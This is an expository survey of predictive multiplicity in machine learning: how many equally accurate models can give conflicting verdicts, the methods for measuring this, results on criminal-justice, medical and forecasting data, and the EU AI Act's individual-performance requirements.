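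PRAXIS is faster but doesn't guarantee a complete list. TreeFARMS treats the unfinished parts of a tree as perfect, whereas PRAXIS estimates them from a quickly built tree that may not be the best available. PRAXIS can therefore drop a question that belongs in some near-optimal trees and miss those trees, although every tree it returns qualifies. On 22 datasets with a known complete list, it found at least 98% of the trees on average. On COMPAS, it found all of them in 0.09 seconds, while TreeFARMS took 65. Heile and colleagues think the few missing trees are unlikely to affect later analyses. This is more certain for averages than for ambiguity, which would change if a missing tree were the only one to reverse someone's verdict.

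### Different trees with the same logic

A long list of trees may contain far fewer distinct rules, because different trees can express the same rule. Suppose a rule gives the kidney to the first of two patients only if she is younger and drinks less. One tree can test age first and another can test drinking first, and they will make the same decision for every pair of patients. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call such trees predictively equivalent in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. Equivalent trees can still behave differently when information is missing. If the first patient is older but her drinking is unknown, the tree that tests drinking first cannot reach a decision, even though her age already rules her out.

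To find the duplicates, McTavish and colleagues turn each tree into a logical formula that lists the combinations of answers leading to each verdict, then simplify it. Two trees are equivalent exactly when their simplified formulas match. On the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS found an average of 12,785 near-optimal trees. Removing trees with a last question that leads to the same verdict whatever the answer left 3,913. These contained 2,135 different rules, about a sixth of the original number of trees.

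Duplicates don't affect ambiguity or discrepancy, because a second copy of a rule reverses the same verdicts as the first. But they can distort self-consistency and other averages. If a list contains ten versions of a rule that accepts an applicant and one version of a rule that rejects her, 91% of the trees accept her, even though only one of the two distinct rules does. McTavish and colleagues show that duplicates distort estimates of feature importance in the same way.

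### Sampling neural networks

No one has a practical way to list all the near-optimal settings of a neural network's weights, so researchers collect a sample of good networks, which Apicella and colleagues call the "empirical Rashomon set". This set contains only networks that the chosen procedure can find. The most direct procedure is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and keep the versions that perform well enough, but each new model requires a full training run.

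Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a method that takes less computation because it produces new models without training them, in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*. Dropout was originally used during training to switch off random parts of a network so that it wouldn't memorize its training data. They apply it after training instead. They copy the trained network, set a few random weights to zero or multiply every weight by a random number close to 1, and keep the copy if its loss is within the tolerance.

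Removing too many weights would ruin the network, so the share removed has to be small. For a simple linear model with standardized features, Hsu, Li and colleagues prove that a copy stays in the near-optimal set with probability at least

$$1 - (1+\lambda)\frac{pM}{\epsilon}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of removing each weight, $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights during training. A smaller $p$ makes a copy more likely to qualify but also more like the original.

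They tested the method on six financial and medical datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. At the same tolerance, dropout usually revealed more conflict than retraining, and it produced each model about 29 to 306 times faster. On two datasets, dropout found a lot of ambiguity where retraining found almost none. Hsu and Calmon had proposed a third method, which deliberately alters the weights to push a chosen case toward each possible verdict. It found the most conflict but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.

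All three methods underestimate ambiguity because they search only some of the competing models. Dropout's copies may also all stay close to the original network, so for very large networks it can find less conflict than retraining. Hsu, Li and colleagues suggest combining the two by retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also uses dropout, because repeated retraining would take much more computation.

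### Can a small sample be trusted?

Two comparisons on the COMPAS data differ on how well sampling detects disagreement between models. Marx and colleagues' sample of linear models missed most of the conflict that exact search found. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of trees with the full TreeFARMS list and found almost the same ambiguity in both.

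| | Marx and colleagues | Frohnapfel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | linear classifiers | small decision trees |
| Size of sample | 1,100 | 500 |
| What varied | penalties on the weights | tree settings, random seed and training data |
| Tolerance | 1 point of error | 5 points of a score combining accuracy and size |
| Ambiguity in the sample | 10% | 48% |
| Ambiguity from exact methods | 44% | 52% |

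The most important difference is probably how varied the models were. Marx and colleagues trained all 1,100 of their models with penalized logistic regression on the same data, changing only the type and strength of the penalty. Many of the models were therefore probably very similar, which would also explain the low discrepancy in their sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained each tree on a different random sample, one fifth the size of the training set, and also varied the tree's depth and how its splits were chosen.

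One experiment used artificial cases to test the effect of varying the training data. Half of the cases came from a region where both labels were equally common, so good models should split evenly on them. When 10,000 trees were trained on the same 8,000 cases, they made similar predictions even in this region, and the estimate of conflict was much too low. An estimate from just 200 trees, each trained on 800 randomly chosen cases, was much closer to the true value. The same pattern appeared in US employment data and in nearly all further tests, which included logistic regression and neural networks. Making the models more varied therefore improves the estimate more than adding more of them.

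The tolerance probably matters too. A tree trained on a small random sample may differ a lot from the others, but it is also likely to be less accurate, so a tolerance of five points keeps many trees that a tolerance of one point would exclude. Frohnapfel and colleagues' exact comparison covers only trees, so it doesn't show how much varying the training data would narrow the gap between 10% and 44% for linear models.

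Their result is compatible with that of Xin and colleagues, who found that sampling misses nearly all good trees. A sample can miss most of the trees and still find most of the conflict, because a single tree that reverses a person's verdict is enough to make that case ambiguous. The 500 sampled trees are a tiny fraction of the more than two million on the full COMPAS list, but together they reverse verdicts for almost as many people. The list probably also contains many duplicate rules, so the sample likely covers a larger share of the distinct rules than these counts suggest.

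Sampling is less predictable when the question is how evenly the models split. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure this with the conflict ratio, the share of models on the less common side of a verdict:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x),\, n_0(x)\}}{n_1(x) + n_0(x)}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of models that give person $x$ each verdict. The ratio ranges from 0, if all the models agree, to 0.5, if they split evenly. The next step is to count the people whose ratio is above a chosen level. The sample overestimated this count on the COMPAS data and tended to underestimate it on European survey data. TreeFARMS counts every tree equally, whereas training produces some trees much more often than others, so the two methods average over different collections of trees.

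A single sampled model that reverses a person's verdict proves that a conflict exists, but agreement among sampled models, however many there are, can't rule one out. If 500 independently sampled models all agree about someone, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the models the procedure produces would reverse the verdict. This limit doesn't cover good models that the procedure never produces, and more sampling wouldn't find them.

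Ruling out a conflict requires an exact method, such as integer programming. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, a linear classifier is near-optimal if its error rate is at most 33.7%. If solving the integer program for a defendant shows that every linear classifier that reverses the defendant's prediction has a higher error rate, then no near-optimal linear classifier reverses it. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so an equally accurate decision tree could still make the opposite prediction.

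### Measuring conflict for individuals under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues study sampling because they want companies to use it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to be appropriately accurate, but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to tell the organizations using it, when appropriate, how it performs for "specific persons". An annex on technical documentation contains similar wording. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers must assess performance for individuals as well as for whole datasets.

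Accuracy is hard to measure for an individual. A new job applicant has no label yet, and the provider may not know who will apply. Her conflict ratio can be calculated without a label. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models conflict heavily over her, none of them can predict her outcome reliably. Arithmetic supports this, because with two possible verdicts, the models on one side must be wrong. A conflict ratio of 0.4 therefore means that at least 40% of the models are wrong about her, whatever her true label is. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers supply a small, varied set of good models with the system, so that its users can calculate the ratio for everyone affected.

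The Act may not require this much. The full text of *Article 13*, published by the European Commission, refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the last four words when they quote it. A provider could argue that reporting accuracy separately for men and women, or for different age groups, is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as only one possible way to comply, and they expect official technical standards to specify how providers must measure performance. There is still time to settle the question before the article takes effect, which will be on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 13*.

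A low conflict ratio would also be weaker evidence than a high one, because models can agree and all be wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that a ratio of zero may only mean that the sample of models wasn't varied enough.

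## How many people receive conflicting verdicts?

Published figures range from 4% of people to nearly everyone. Some of this spread reflects real differences between prediction problems, but much of it depends on what researchers count. Counting everyone whose verdict at least one good model would reverse usually gives a much larger figure than measuring how often good models conflict.

### Eight datasets on reoffending

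In 2020, Marx and colleagues defined ambiguity and discrepancy and published counts for real datasets. They built eight datasets from three sources of US records: the COMPAS data, a survey of felony defendants in large urban counties, and a study of prisoners released in 1994. Each dataset has between 5,380 and 114,522 cases and about 20 features. The models predict rearrest in seven of the datasets, either for any crime or for a violent or drug-related one, and failure to appear in court in the eighth.

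Marx and colleagues duplicated cases with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The best linear classifiers were wrong on 31% to 38% of the training cases. At a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset, had a verdict that at least one competing linear classifier reversed. The error rates were too similar to explain this range, so a developer who knew only that a model was wrong about a third of the time couldn't tell whether a few verdicts or half of them depended on the choice of model.

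The share can also differ between groups within one dataset. When the models predicted violent rearrest, competing classifiers reversed the verdicts of 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. A court's choice among nearly equally accurate models could therefore change the verdicts of about twice as large a share of African-Americans. This doesn't mean that the models were harsher on them, because a reversal can go in either direction.

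These counts depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search for models that disagree. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, tried two approximate searches because the exact programs had produced no results on their data after several hours. The quicker search trains a series of models under increasing pressure to differ from the most accurate one. At a tolerance of one point, it found conflicting verdicts for 12% of people in the COMPAS data. The slower search trains a separate model to reverse each case's verdict, as Marx and colleagues' exact search does, and it found conflicts for 50%.

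Ali and colleagues saw the same gap in records of police stops in New York, where the models predict whether officers will find a weapon. The quicker search found conflicts for 12% of people and the slower one for 53%. A figure of 12% could therefore reflect the search more than the prediction problem. The 50% for COMPAS isn't directly comparable with the 44% from Marx and colleagues' exact search, because the two teams prepared the data differently.

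### Conflicts in risk scores

Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked for conflicting risk estimates in seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. They used logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. In all seven, every person's estimate differed at least slightly between competing models. To find differences that might matter, they counted the people whose estimate changed by at least 20 percentage points under some competing model, at a tolerance of 1%.

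| Predicted outcome | Estimates that at least one good model moves by 20 points | Most estimates that any single good model moves by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

About 95.8% of apnea patients could receive a very different estimate from some good model. But replacing a clinic's model with any one competitor would change the estimate that much for at most about one patient in 80. It would therefore take around 80 models to account for all the affected patients. For breast cancer and rearrest, it would take at least ten.

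In predictions of rearrest, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found large conflicts for 39% of African-Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. African-Americans had the lowest share here, although Marx and colleagues had found them to be the more affected group in yes-or-no predictions of violent rearrest. A group with few conflicts in one problem may therefore have many in another, so developers have to measure each group again whenever the outcome, the type of model or the definition of conflict changes.

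### Retraining on different samples

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency, which shows how often ordinary retraining would change a verdict. They trained 101 random forests, each on a different random sample of the training cases. A random forest is a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. They repeated the experiment for ten different divisions of the data into training and test cases.

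About half of the defendants in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the forests disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of all defendants, the forests split almost evenly, so the verdict depended on which random sample the developer used. These figures imply that two randomly chosen forests disagreed about roughly 20% of defendants or more.

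Verdicts were much more stable on a dataset of US census records, where models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, which means that no more than about 5% of the forests differed from the majority. However, predictions were less consistent for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues compared the whole distribution of self-consistency in each group and found an average difference of 0.127, out of a possible maximum of about 0.5. The difference between racial groups in the COMPAS data was only 0.007, and the researchers rarely found large group differences in their other tests.

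The COMPAS result is stronger evidence of arbitrary verdicts than high ambiguity would be, because it doesn't rely on finding one unusual model. But the result still depends on the training process, and Cooper and colleagues didn't exclude the less accurate forests. They also used a flexible type of model and changed the training data each time, both of which can make predictions less stable. A developer who always used the same data and a simpler type of model might see far fewer verdicts change.

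### High agreement in Catalan prisons

The best evidence that conflict can be mild comes from Singh and Castillo's 2026 study of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 features, such as a prisoner's age at the time of the crime, education level and disciplinary record. Staff consider its ratings when planning rehabilitation and preparing evaluations for the judges who decide on parole.

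Singh and Castillo wanted to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison within five years for a new crime. Some people return for an offense they committed before their first term, so Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that labels each case. They used it to build a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and held back the 1,881 people released in 2019 as a test set.

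Their models are scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a prisoner's features and predict a return to prison if the total reaches a cut-off. They first searched for the most accurate scoring system. Then they looked for others within 1% of its accuracy whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs from different starting points produced the pool of 78 models.

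### How much could 78 models disagree?

Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest average agreement that any set of models could have, given its error rate. Suppose that $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person. The other $K - r$ are right, and each of them conflicts with each of the $r$ that are wrong, which makes $r(K - r)$ conflicting pairs. For a given average error rate, the total number of conflicts across all people is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible. The average self-consistency is therefore at least

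$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, which equals $K$ times the average error rate. The correction term $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, and it is needed because the number of models wrong about any one person must be a whole number.

The four linear classifiers in the earlier example with 100 cases reach this minimum. Each is wrong about a different 25 cases, so on each case exactly one model is wrong. That model conflicts with the other three, so three of the six pairs conflict and self-consistency is 50%. If all four were wrong about the same 25 cases, they would have the same error rates but never conflict.

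The new scoring systems were wrong about roughly 35% of the people in the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula gives a minimum average agreement of about 54%, close to the level expected if every model made its mistakes at random, independently of the others. Singh and Castillo observed 91% agreement, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. Agreement also stayed well above the minimum when they raised the tolerance to 5%, drew smaller pools of 5 to 25 models, or looked at each demographic group separately.

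The models gave many features very different numbers of points, but they agreed on most people because they mostly made the same mistakes. If each model is wrong about 35% of people and a typical pair conflicts on 9%, then both models are wrong about the same 31% or so. Singh and Castillo conclude that having many similarly accurate models doesn't necessarily lead to severe conflict. High agreement is not evidence of high accuracy, however, and switching models would not have helped most of the people whom one of them misjudged.

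### Does RisCanvi contradict the earlier results?

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different measures. At least one of the 78 models dissented for about 30% of people, which is well within Marx and colleagues' range of 4% to 53%. The true ambiguity could be higher, because Singh and Castillo didn't search, person by person, for a model that would reverse the verdict, and they leave that for future work. The models in the earlier results also agreed more often than the headline figures might lead readers to think. On the COMPAS data, even the linear classifier that differed most from the baseline agreed with it on 83% of defendants.

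The difference from Cooper and colleagues' result is harder to explain, since both teams measured how often two randomly chosen models agree. The models agreed 91% of the time for RisCanvi and at most about 80% for the random forests on COMPAS. But the teams produced their models very differently, and Singh and Castillo trained all 78 of theirs on the same data, which Frohnapfel and colleagues found can hide much of the conflict. Retraining the scoring systems on different samples of prisoners might therefore lower the 91%.

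Singh and Castillo also accepted fewer kinds of model. They required that a score never fall when a risk factor got worse, and they kept only models with similar error rates across groups. They suggest that these requirements may have excluded models that would have conflicted more. If so, sensible restrictions adopted for other reasons could also reduce conflict. Their study doesn't test this directly because it has no comparison pool without the restrictions. They caution that their results come from a single system in one legal setting.

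### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose handling cases where the models disagree by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. This rule predicts a return to prison only if all 78 models do. Marx and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2020, advising developers to consider giving the favorable prediction to people with conflicting ones.

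The table compares the rule with RisCanvi and with the average of ten new scoring systems, each used alone.

| Result on the 2019 releases | RisCanvi | New scoring system | Lowest score of 78 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Share of non-returners predicted to return | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Share of returners predicted not to return | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's accuracy is misleading. About 71% of the people released in 2019 did not return, so a model that predicted nobody would return would also be about 71% accurate. RisCanvi came close to predicting this and missed most of the people who did return.

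Compared with a single new scoring system, the lowest-score rule would wrongly label about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people as likely to return, but it would miss about 75 more who did return. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight society gives to longer or stricter sentences for people who would not have reoffended and to crimes that closer supervision might have prevented.

The gain in accuracy isn't strong evidence that the lowest score is the most informative. When the 2019 prisoners left prison, it was too early to know which people released in the previous four years would stay out for five. The training data therefore included people from those years who had already returned, but none who hadn't. About 55% of the training cases were returners, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, so almost any rule that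 lowers scores could improve their accuracy.

Singh and Castillo acknowledge this but point out that the same gap would exist whenever a prison service trained a model on recent releases. They also report balanced accuracy, which gives returners and non-returners equal weight. By that measure, the rule scored 70.6%, only slightly better than a single scoring system at 70.0%. It also did better than combining the models' predictions or picking a model at random for each person.

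Singh and Castillo's main argument for the lowest-score rule is legal and moral. Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behavior, which leaves room for doubt, and criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in the defendant's favor. A prisoner usually cannot see the scoring rule, let alone find an equally good model that would have rated him lower. The lowest-score rule automatically gives him the lower score that a successful appeal would have won. They limit the argument to decisions that punish people, where an overestimate harms the individual.

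The result depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a larger pool tends to label fewer people as high-risk. If the prison service searched the whole near-optimal set, it would have to give a favorable verdict to everyone who received one from at least one model in the set. Someone must therefore decide how many models to include and how accurate they have to be, and those decisions would affect who gets parole.

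### Time-series forecasts

*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, published in October 2026, provides evidence from forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand, exchange rates and the price of Bitcoin. The experiments covered 11 datasets and 19 neural network designs, each trained with ten random seeds and several settings. A model counted as near-optimal if its error on held-out data was within 5% of the lowest. Each model predicts whether the quantity will rise or fall at every step, so the steps on which models conflict can be counted, even though these forecasts aren't verdicts about people.

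On average, some models predicted a rise and others a fall at 80% of steps, but typically only 20% of the models opposed the majority. These averages imply that two randomly chosen models would agree on the direction roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Most models usually agreed, but a forecaster who looked only at the 80% figure might conclude that they were nearly useless for predicting direction.

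Datasets varied widely around this average. At least one model disagreed with the majority at every step for both exchange rates and readings from power-grid transformers, but the minority typically included 41% of models for exchange rates and 23% for the transformer readings. In one Bitcoin forecast, 75 of 173 models predicted a higher price after a week and 98 predicted a lower one. In a forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models predicted that the peak would come the same evening and 167 predicted the following morning.

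Some conflicts in direction are too small to matter. In a set of US economic statistics, models disagreed at 47% of steps about whether the series would rise or fall. When the forecasts are drawn as lines on a common scale, the steepest rise and steepest fall at a typical step differ by 5.5 degrees, compared with 118 degrees for exchange rates. Counting rises and falls treats both kinds of disagreement alike, just as a 50% cut-off gives opposite verdicts to risk scores of 49% and 51%.

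### Could be reversed, or often would be?

Counting everyone whose verdict a model within the tolerance could reverse shows how many verdicts the data and the accuracy requirement don't settle. A court should therefore be wary of a developer who defends a verdict by saying the most accurate model produced it, when another model with almost the same accuracy would have reversed it.

But this doesn't prove that the verdict was arbitrary. Marx and colleagues' exact search builds a model specifically to reverse each defendant's verdict, and a developer who wasn't trying to do that might never have produced it. If 999 out of 1,000 ordinary training runs would have given the same verdict, the defendant can't reasonably call it a matter of luck, though she can still say that the evidence against her is incomplete.

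Luck is a much better description of the verdicts for the quarter of COMPAS defendants on whom the random forests split almost evenly, because retraining alone could easily have changed them. If an agency can review only some cases by hand, these are the most urgent to review. A count of everyone whose verdict could change is less helpful for choosing cases, especially when it is very high. For example, knowing that 95.8% of apnea patients could receive a very different estimate doesn't help a clinic decide which of them need a second opinion.

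How often a verdict would be reversed depends on which models are compared. A company could report excellent agreement by training many near-copies of one model, or poor agreement by including carelessly trained ones. An agreement figure is credible only if the company varied the training data and settings in ways it might really have chosen, and discarded models that were clearly less accurate.

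As a compromise, Frohnapfel and colleagues count the people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level. At a level of zero, the count equals ordinary ambiguity. At 40%, it includes only people about whom the models are close to evenly split. Someone still has to choose the level, and a level that is reasonable for recommending films would be too lenient for parole.

The claim that verdicts are close to coin flips requires evidence of how often they change across models, and one model that gives a different verdict is not enough. On the COMPAS data, results from random forests support the claim for about a quarter of defendants. For 44% of defendants, some linear classifier could reverse the verdict, but many of them may have received the verdict that almost any ordinary linear model would have given.

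## Why do equally accurate models disagree, and on which cases?

Several models can fit the same data equally well when outcomes are partly random, some kinds of people are rare in the data, or a useful feature is missing. The model class may also be too simple for the pattern, and training can involve randomness. More data removes the disagreement in only some of these situations.

### Noisy outcomes

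Two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day he leaves. Researchers call this randomness in the labels noise, a term that also covers clerical errors.

Noise makes good models harder to tell apart from slightly worse ones. Suppose each label has a probability $\rho$ of flipping to the wrong value. A model with error $L$ on the original labels then has an expected error of

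$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)L$$

The difference between any two models' errors is therefore multiplied by $1 - 2\rho$. If a quarter of the labels flip ($\rho = 0.25$), a model that was two points worse than the best one becomes one point worse, so it now falls within a one-point tolerance.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, connect noise to the near-optimal set in two ways. Their main argument has four steps:

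1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test their models, so they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is near-optimal.

They confirmed the fourth step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. But a larger fraction of a smaller class may still contain fewer models, so this argument doesn't show that noise increases conflict between models.

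Their second argument does address conflict, and it keeps the class fixed. They collect the distinct lists of predictions that good models produce and measure how often two of these lists differ, on average. If the lowest error in the class is $e$ and the tolerance is $\epsilon$, this average is at most

$$2(e+\epsilon)(1-e-\epsilon) + 2\epsilon$$

With a tolerance of one point, the limit is about 13% when the best model errs on 5% of cases and about 35% when it errs on 20%. Noise raises the error and therefore the limit, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee more conflict.

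To test whether noise increases disagreement between good models, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and used TreeFARMS to list the good trees each time. The number of good trees rose on average, and on most datasets the average difference between their predictions rose too. On two datasets that difference stayed about the same, probably because the data were already noisy. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger near-optimal sets is mostly experimental. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, but that it is easy to construct datasets with very few.

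*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the usual rule that more data will not help when uncertainty comes mainly from randomness. This is true for predicting the outcome, but more data can still help to choose between models. Flipping a quarter of the labels roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell the same two models apart. If a person's true risk of reoffending is 30%, enough data should bring well-chosen models to the same prediction, even though it will be wrong for 30% of such people. If the true risk is exactly 50%, tiny differences between models can reverse the prediction no matter how much data there is.

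### Thin data and missing features

Models also disagree about people who are rare in the training data. Suppose a bank has thousands of records of borrowers in their forties but only five of borrowers over 80. A model can make almost any predictions for the over-80s and add at most five errors, so the near-optimal set will contain models that make very different predictions for them. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that collecting more data can usually reduce this kind of uncertainty.

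The new data have to cover the right people, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove from uncertainty that requires a different source. If the bank never lends to anyone over 80, another million records of its borrowers won't show whether such people repay. The bank would have to lend to some of them or get records from another bank that does.

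A missing feature can make a predictable outcome look random. Suppose half the patients with a certain medical record carry a gene that gives them a 90% risk of an illness, and the other half have a 10% risk. If the record doesn't include the gene, they all appear to have a 50% risk, and small differences between models will reverse the predictions for them. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that a model that meets a strong calibration condition can estimate how much the true risks vary among the cases it lumps together, as well as their average.

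A genetic test would separate the two groups, but more patients with the same incomplete records would not. However, an extra feature also gives models more ways to differ, and the 2025 paper on explainable AI points out that fitting a model with more features requires a larger dataset. A hospital that adds the gene to its records may therefore have fewer patients with unpredictable outcomes but more disagreement between models until it has tested enough people.

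### A model class that cannot fit the pattern

The four best linear classifiers in the earlier example with 100 cases disagree even though the data have no noise, no missing features and plenty of cases in every group. They would still be tied with 100 million cases in the same proportions, and only a richer class of models would remove the disagreement.

In real data, an unsuitable model class is easy to mistake for noise. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes networks that predict each label and estimate how noisy it is. Even when the labels contain no noise, these estimates include any variation the network fails to explain, whether because of limited data, an unsuitable model class or poor training. A high noise estimate is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is random.

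### Chance in training

Some models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, have a single best solution for a given dataset, so training gives the same model wherever it starts. A neural network usually has many good solutions, and chance determines which one training reaches. Training starts from random weights, goes through the cases in random order and often uses dropout, which turns off random units at each step.

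In their September 2026 study, Apicella and colleagues varied networks' starting weights, data order and dropout, using three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Varying the starting weights produced more conflict than varying the data order, but fewer good networks, because it spread their accuracies more widely. On the tabular datasets, dropout had much the same effect as data order. On recordings of spoken letters, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 1.7 percentage points for starting weights and 0.8 for dropout. When all three varied together, the results resembled those for starting weights alone.

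The source of randomness mattered much less for images. The study used different network designs for tables and images, so its results can't show why.

These results are consistent with the finding that noise tends to increase both the number of good trees and how much they differ. Semenova and colleagues counted all the good trees in a class, whereas Apicella and colleagues counted how many of 100 trained networks were good enough. Adding models to a set can't lower its ambiguity, but a set of 90 near-copies can have less ambiguity than a different set of 20 varied models.

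A developer can make training repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) asks whether always selecting one model this way resolves the conflict or merely hides it. The paper identifies another source of chance, which is who happens to end up in the training data. Even a training process with no randomness would produce a different model from a different sample.

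More data should reduce differences between samples, because large samples from the same population resemble each other. It is less clear how much it would reduce the effect of starting weights. Apicella and colleagues did not vary the amount of data.

### Which cases are affected?

On several datasets in that study, nearly all the good networks agreed on most cases, and their disagreements were concentrated in a small minority. On the two image datasets, disagreements were spread over more cases.

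Cases near the decision boundary, where a model's score is close to the cut-off, are an obvious source of disagreement. The average score that several models give a case limits how many of them can disagree. With a cut-off of 50%, an average of 95% means that at most one model in ten can score the case below the cut-off, while an average of 55% allows up to nine in ten.

The average can still be misleading if the models' scores change sharply between very similar cases, which is more likely where there are few training cases. Banerjee and colleagues therefore combine two quantities. The ensemble margin is the distance between the models' average score and 50%, and local variability is how much each model's score changes when the case changes slightly. For $M$ models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with average score $\bar{f}(x)$, and $S$ slightly altered copies $v_1, \dots, v_S$ of case $x$, their consistency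 score is

$$c(x) = \left|\bar{f}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

Suppose a case's average score is 80%. If small alterations change the models' scores by 5 points on average, consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If they change the scores by 25 points, consistency is 0.05. A case with an average score of 56% and changes of 1 point also gets 0.05, because its average is close to the boundary.

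They tested the measure on language models trained to classify film reviews, pairs of sentences, census records and bank customers. For each task, they collected 100 models within three percentage points of the best one. Consistency scores from a small group of these models tracked conflict among all 100 more closely than margin or variability did alone. Using five models instead of one improved the results considerably, while increasing the number from five to ten helped less. Some of this success follows from the setup, because the small groups came from the same 100 models and a large average margin already rules out much conflict.

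Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a small group of models is very likely to give a stable case nearly as high a score as the whole near-optimal set would. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the numbers of models and altered copies grow. But the proof assumes that every good model's score for the case is close to the average, so it can support confidence in a stable verdict while giving no guarantee for the cases on which models disagree most.

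Another way to find unstable cases is to measure how far they are from the training data. In their work on software updates, Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained networks that account for this distance. The networks' uncertainty estimates were generally a good guide to the cases they disagreed on, but a poor guide to disagreements among ordinary networks. The affected cases therefore depend partly on the type of model.

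The same study tested whether conflict among current good models helps identify the predictions that a future update will change. It simulated a small update by comparing a network trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it, and a large update by starting from half the data instead. The cases on which good models conflicted included 73% to 91% of the predictions that changed in the small update and 44% to 68% of those that changed in the large one. On a credit dataset, ordinary networks conflicted on only about 5% of test cases, but these included 85% of the predictions that the small update changed. A company can therefore identify in advance many of the customers whose predictions a small update might change, but it would miss many of those affected by a large one.

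### When must independently trained models nearly agree?

Two very accurate models must agree on most cases because both make predictions close to the labels. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that models with high error must also nearly agree if a model twice as large would be hardly any better.

They consider models that output numbers, such as risk estimates, and measure error by the mean squared difference from the label, written MSE. They define disagreement $D$ as the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. The proof compares models $f_1$ and $f_2$ with a third model, $\bar{f}$, which outputs the average of their predictions. Expanding the squares gives

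$$D(f_1, f_2) = 2\left(\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar{f})\right)$$

For example, suppose the label is 1 and the models predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, and the squared error of their average, 0.7, is 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.26 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between the predictions. The more two models disagree, the more their average improves on them, so if averaging can't improve them much, they can't disagree much.

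The next step limits how good the average can be. If each model is a neural network with $n$ internal units, a developer can place the two side by side and average their outputs, which makes a network with $2n$ units. The average therefore can't have a lower error than the best network of that size. Write $R(F_n)$ for the lowest possible error with $n$ units, and suppose both models are within $\epsilon$ of it. Then

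$$D(f_1, f_2) \leq 4\left(R(F_n) - R(F_{2n}) + \epsilon\right)$$

The same bound holds for regression trees, which predict numbers, if size is measured by depth instead of the number of units. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first produces a tree of at most twice the depth that can output the average of their predictions.

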